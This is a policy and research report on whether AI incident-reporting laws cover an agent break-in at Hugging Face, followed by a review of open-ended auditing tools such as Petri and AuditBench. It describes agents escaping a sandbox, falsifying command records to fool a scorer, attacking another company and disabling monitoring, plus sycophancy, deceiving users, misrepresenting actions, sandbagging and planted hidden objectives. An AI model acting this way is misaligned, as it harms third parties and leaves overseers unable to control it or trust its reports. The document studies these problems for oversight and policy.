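California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the definition as the bill stood in September 2025, shortly before it became law. An event has to meet at least one of four descriptions:

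| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results | No reported theft of such weights and no reported injury |
| Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises | The conduct fits, but the reported damage is far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
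| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but no one has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion, and the law does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

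Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes an injury. One out-of-control agent that causes a minor injury would therefore meet this part of the definition, but 700 agents breaking into a company that stores datasets would not. This ranking is strange, because an attack on computers can be extremely serious without physically hurting anyone.

The harm requirement was a late addition. According to the Assembly committee, legislators responded to opponents by limiting certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". An earlier version of the bill would therefore probably have covered the break-in as a loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt.

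The deception clause is the only one that requires neither injury nor catastrophic damage. On a plain reading, its evaluation exception does not apply to the break-in, even though the break-in started in an evaluation. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to find out whether models can attack practice software.

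It is less certain whether the agents deceived OpenAI "to subvert the controls or monitoring." They falsified records of some of the commands they ran, but they did so to fool the scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer measures performance and is not a monitor. OpenAI could also argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased, but that would be awkward because the company has called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models present the possibility of loss of control.

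*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Because this is a news report of the state's position, it is weak evidence of how officials read the deception clause. They may have decided that the falsified records did not count, or that the whole event fell under the evaluation exception. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

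A later case may be a better test of the clause. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by deception during ordinary work, the evaluation exception would not apply. The state would still have to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

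Other parts of SB 53 do cover models that a company uses internally. A large developer's published framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months. The law therefore identifies the hazard of a model escaping its controls inside the company and requires developers to plan for it, but it requires a report of such an event only if someone is hurt or one of the other clauses applies.

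### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply in July. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "safety incident" more broadly. It could include a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. The break-in would have had a good chance of meeting that definition, although the developer could have disputed how much the risk had increased. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the law closer to California's.

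The European Union's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not they hurt anyone. It asks signatories to report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than any of California's clauses do. The code may be harder to apply to a research model that its developer never puts on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack.

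Because of these differences, a company could have to report an incident to EU authorities but not to the state where it happened. The differences come from choices about what an incident report is for. An injury requirement makes sense if reports are meant to record harm, but it removes most of the useful cases if they are meant to give early warning. A nuclear regulator would similarly learn very little if it studied only the events that damaged a reactor core.

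### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit rests on two much broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither depends on a list of AI hazards, much like the general duty clause that American safety inspectors can use after an accident with an unlisted chemical.

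Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

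OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

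These statements conflict less than they seem to, because an event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable. Before July, nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack on a company. But by 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using an internal server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Another escape from the sandbox was therefore foreseeable, even though the particular route to Hugging Face would have been very hard to predict. The evidence for this was recorded before the attack, so this claim is less open to hindsight bias than most claims about what a company should have known.

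The suit may also show the limits of relying on general laws. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. He also wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more. But a court may take years to decide, and it will be judging tests that OpenAI has already changed.

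### The case for narrow reporting duties

There are good reasons to limit what developers must report, the most practical being the number of reports. Agents often try forbidden shortcuts, and most of these attempts come to nothing. If a developer runs a million agents a month and one in 1,000 tries to get around a control, a duty to report every attempt would produce 1,000 reports from that company alone, and officials could easily overlook the one that mattered. California's injury requirement avoids this problem. Another advantage is that a company and a regulator can usually agree on whether someone was hurt.

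The evaluation exception also has a sound purpose. If a developer tests whether a model will disable its monitor, and the model does, the test has worked. A developer that had to report every such result as an incident would have a reason to run fewer or gentler tests. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

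Legislators also know little about which rules will work. Ziosi and twelve others write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that rules made too early can lock in ineffective policies, but waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. On that view, it is reasonable to start with a few clear duties and add to them.

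This argument also shows the weakness of the present definition. A law intended to produce evidence about AI risk did not require a report on the best-documented incident of the year. Ziosi and the other contributors themselves say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI voluntarily published a great deal, but only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The warnings from May and June did not become public until August.

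A definition could cover the break-in without covering every failed attempt. For example, the law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, or reaches the internet from an environment that should be offline. Both events are about as easy to verify as an injury and much rarer than agents trying a shortcut. Smaller incidents could go into the confidential summaries that developers already send the state every three months.

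The reporting deadline would matter as much as the definition. If such a duty had applied to the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, a report would have been due within 15 days, by about 10 June, a month before the attack. A report on the activity they traced on 27 June would not have been due until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

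## Tests that look for AI behaviour no definition lists

Developers can also use open-ended testing, in which people or software explore a model without being told exactly what to look for. It is meant to catch behaviour that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI released a model with such a behaviour in April 2025, even though some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

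On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

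The update had been through four kinds of test:

| Test | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
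| Small trial with users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on checks. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

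OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. By that standard the behaviour was listed but not controlled, although the release tests missed it. OpenAI came close to screening it out, but managers weighed the testers' unease against good scores and decided to launch.

A larger trial with users would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people like the answers, and people often like being agreed with. It would only estimate their preference more precisely. If 55% of users prefer the new model, a trial with 400 people gives a 95% range of about 50% to 60%, and one with 40,000 narrows it to about 54.5% to 55.5%. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of approval it had partly trained it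 on.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. HAZOP teams have the same difficulty with combined failures when they study a plant one section at a time.

After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It promised to give hands-on checks more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release.

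The new evaluations should help detect another sycophantic model. The rule about testers' impressions could help detect a problem nobody has named yet, because testers can object without pointing to a failed test. But adding testers, like adding tests, produces more false alarms, so someone still has to decide how much unease among testers is enough to stop a launch.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

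In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find a problem without knowing what it is. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the behaviour. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. This suggests that access matters, but with only one team in the weaker position, the result could also be due to differences between the people on the teams. *AuditBench* also mentions a later study in which prompts and replies were not enough to identify models that deliberately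 underperformed, which makes access a more plausible explanation.

The result shows that people can find a problem that nobody has described to them. It gives only a rough estimate of how often they would, since three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Players in such a game also expect to find something, whereas a developer checking a new model has to decide when to stop looking.

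Exercises like this are hard to repeat because the participants can't search for the same objective again once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted, by holding hundreds of conversations with each test model.

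### How Petri generates and scores a conversation

Petri is an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A person first writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to try. In one example from *Petri* (2025), the model under test is a financial adviser. It learns from a file that it will be updated the next day to favour high-risk investments for every client, because these bring in more fees. The auditor's task is to see whether the model tries to protect its present goals.

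An AI model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the files, tools and replies that the model under test encounters. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A second AI model, the judge, picks out important passages and scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Researchers sort the conversations by score and read the most worrying ones.

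Anthropic tried this on 14 models with 111 seeds. It used five models as auditors and the same five as judges, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic considered concerning.

Some findings went beyond what the seeds described. Several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for. Anthropic already knew about this tendency, but follow-up tests showed a behaviour that few people would have put on a list of hazards: models sometimes tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

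Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes another example. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and researchers who read the conversations noticed that it repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented what it had done. The rubric scored unrequested actions and deception separately, so someone had to read the conversations to connect them.

Anthropic warns that the judge can also flag harmless behaviour and miss subtle misbehaviour, but gives no rate for either error. Some judges marked conversations as misaligned even when this went against the scoring instructions, apparently because they were responding to something else. Adding categories such as "disappointing behaviour" seemed to reduce this. As a judge, GPT-5 also tended to give OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did.

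### How often an automated auditor finds a planted behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues measured success rates on many more models, 56 in all. They chose 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of a model to have each one. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

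| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus Petri's results from its standard seeds | 30.9% |
| The same, plus the best tool tested | 58.0% |

The best tool used another AI model to write many text fragments for the tested model to continue. This took the tested model out of its usual assistant role, in which it had learned not to reveal the behaviour.

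Petri's results helped the investigator identify some behaviours. One group of models deferred to users even when the users were wrong, much as GPT-4o did in April 2025. The investigator identified this in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary conversation and in 41 of 64 with Petri's results. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without Petri's results and in only 37 of 64 with them. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own, and about half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. A prepared list of concerns can therefore distract an investigator from a problem it would have found by asking its own questions.

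Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden behaviour would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that behaviours that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones.

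These success rates are reported without a false-positive rate. Every model had a planted behaviour, and an investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Some guesses counted as wrong may have correctly described quirks the original model already had. But some leads were certainly false. One technique, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

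The missing false-alarm rate matters because most models a developer tests may have nothing seriously wrong with them. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an auditor catches 58% of these but also raises an alarm about 30% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 6 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so fewer than one in five would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, about three in four would be correct.

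Anthropic ran a different exercise in which a person working with an auditing agent had to tell three models that sabotaged work apart from two harmless ones. Including harmless models makes this a better design for measuring false alarms, but it needs many more of them, because an auditor who correctly cleared both could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### The lists inside an open-ended test

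Open-ended testing still depends on a written list, which in Petri is the set of seeds given to the auditor. People write these seeds because Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Some seeds are very open. In one, the auditor must communicate only with up and down arrows and try to get the model to misbehave. But most describe a particular temptation, and the standard set concentrates on dramatic ones such as opportunities for sabotage.

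The seeds also affect the scores. Suppose 5 of 111 seeds give a model a reason to deceive someone, and it deceives in those conversations and no others. Its deception rate would be 4.5%. Adding ten more such seeds would raise the rate to 12.4%, although the model had not changed. Anthropic therefore advises people to use the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

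The 36 scoring dimensions are another list, though one of them, "misaligned behaviour", is a deliberate catch-all for anything concerning. Like "loss of containment" in a chemical plant's analysis, it covers almost any problem but gives little help in recognising one. By October 2025 there was also a dimension for encouraging users' delusions, which Anthropic calls an extreme form of sycophancy. The judge could score that behaviour separately only after someone had thought of it.

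Finally, researchers have to decide which scores deserve attention. In its tests of models that report wrongdoing, Anthropic counted only conversations that scored 9 or 10. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 seeds on each model and kept the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. A mild fault that appears in every conversation could score low each time, even if it does considerable harm across millions of users.

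Using the same tool widely could spread its blind spots. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has now handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make it independent of any one developer, which should make the results more credible. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, but developers who all rely on those seeds would still tend to overlook the same things. They would learn more if each wrote some of its own.

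### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Petri's simulated conversations contain many clues that they are tests. Anthropic found that some messages were dated before the model's training ended, so they could not be live. The auditor also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats.

To make the tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. A model that had shown awareness in 40% of its tests would still show it in about 21% after such a cut. The researchers worked mainly from cases where a model stated its suspicion in its written reasoning, and they had no firm evidence about unstated suspicions.

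Greater realism also made good scores harder to interpret. The researchers hid the opportunities to misbehave among more ordinary material, and some models failed to detect them. A model that misses an opportunity gets the same good score as one that detects it and doesn't take it.

Anthropic later gave the auditor the instructions, tools and code from real products. In tests for cheating on tasks, a measure of realism called the "win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models did not cheat significantly more or less often. Recognising the test may have made little difference to this kind of cheating, or the models may have recognised the improved tests just as easily. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use would help to settle this, but only if someone looks for the right behaviour in both.

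### The share that remains unfound

Testers can find behaviour outside a written list, but nobody can yet estimate what share of it they find. The 58% success rate applies to 14 behaviours that researchers chose and planted, so they knew the total. With an ordinary model, they don't know how many problems they have missed. Comparing two auditors' findings, as in the capture-recapture estimates for hazard lists, would not solve this if both auditors use the same seeds and tend to miss the same behaviours.

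Tests on past incidents do not provide the figure either. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI replayed the July break-in to test its newer monitoring system, but the company ran the test itself and had improved the system after studying that incident.

One part of the new system could eventually give a partial estimate. The system's first stage uses probes, which look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to an AI reviewer. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the estimated number missed by the probes across all unflagged activity would be about 60, with a 95% range of roughly 12 to 175. Even with a larger sample, the estimate would not include problems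 that the reviewer also fails to recognise.
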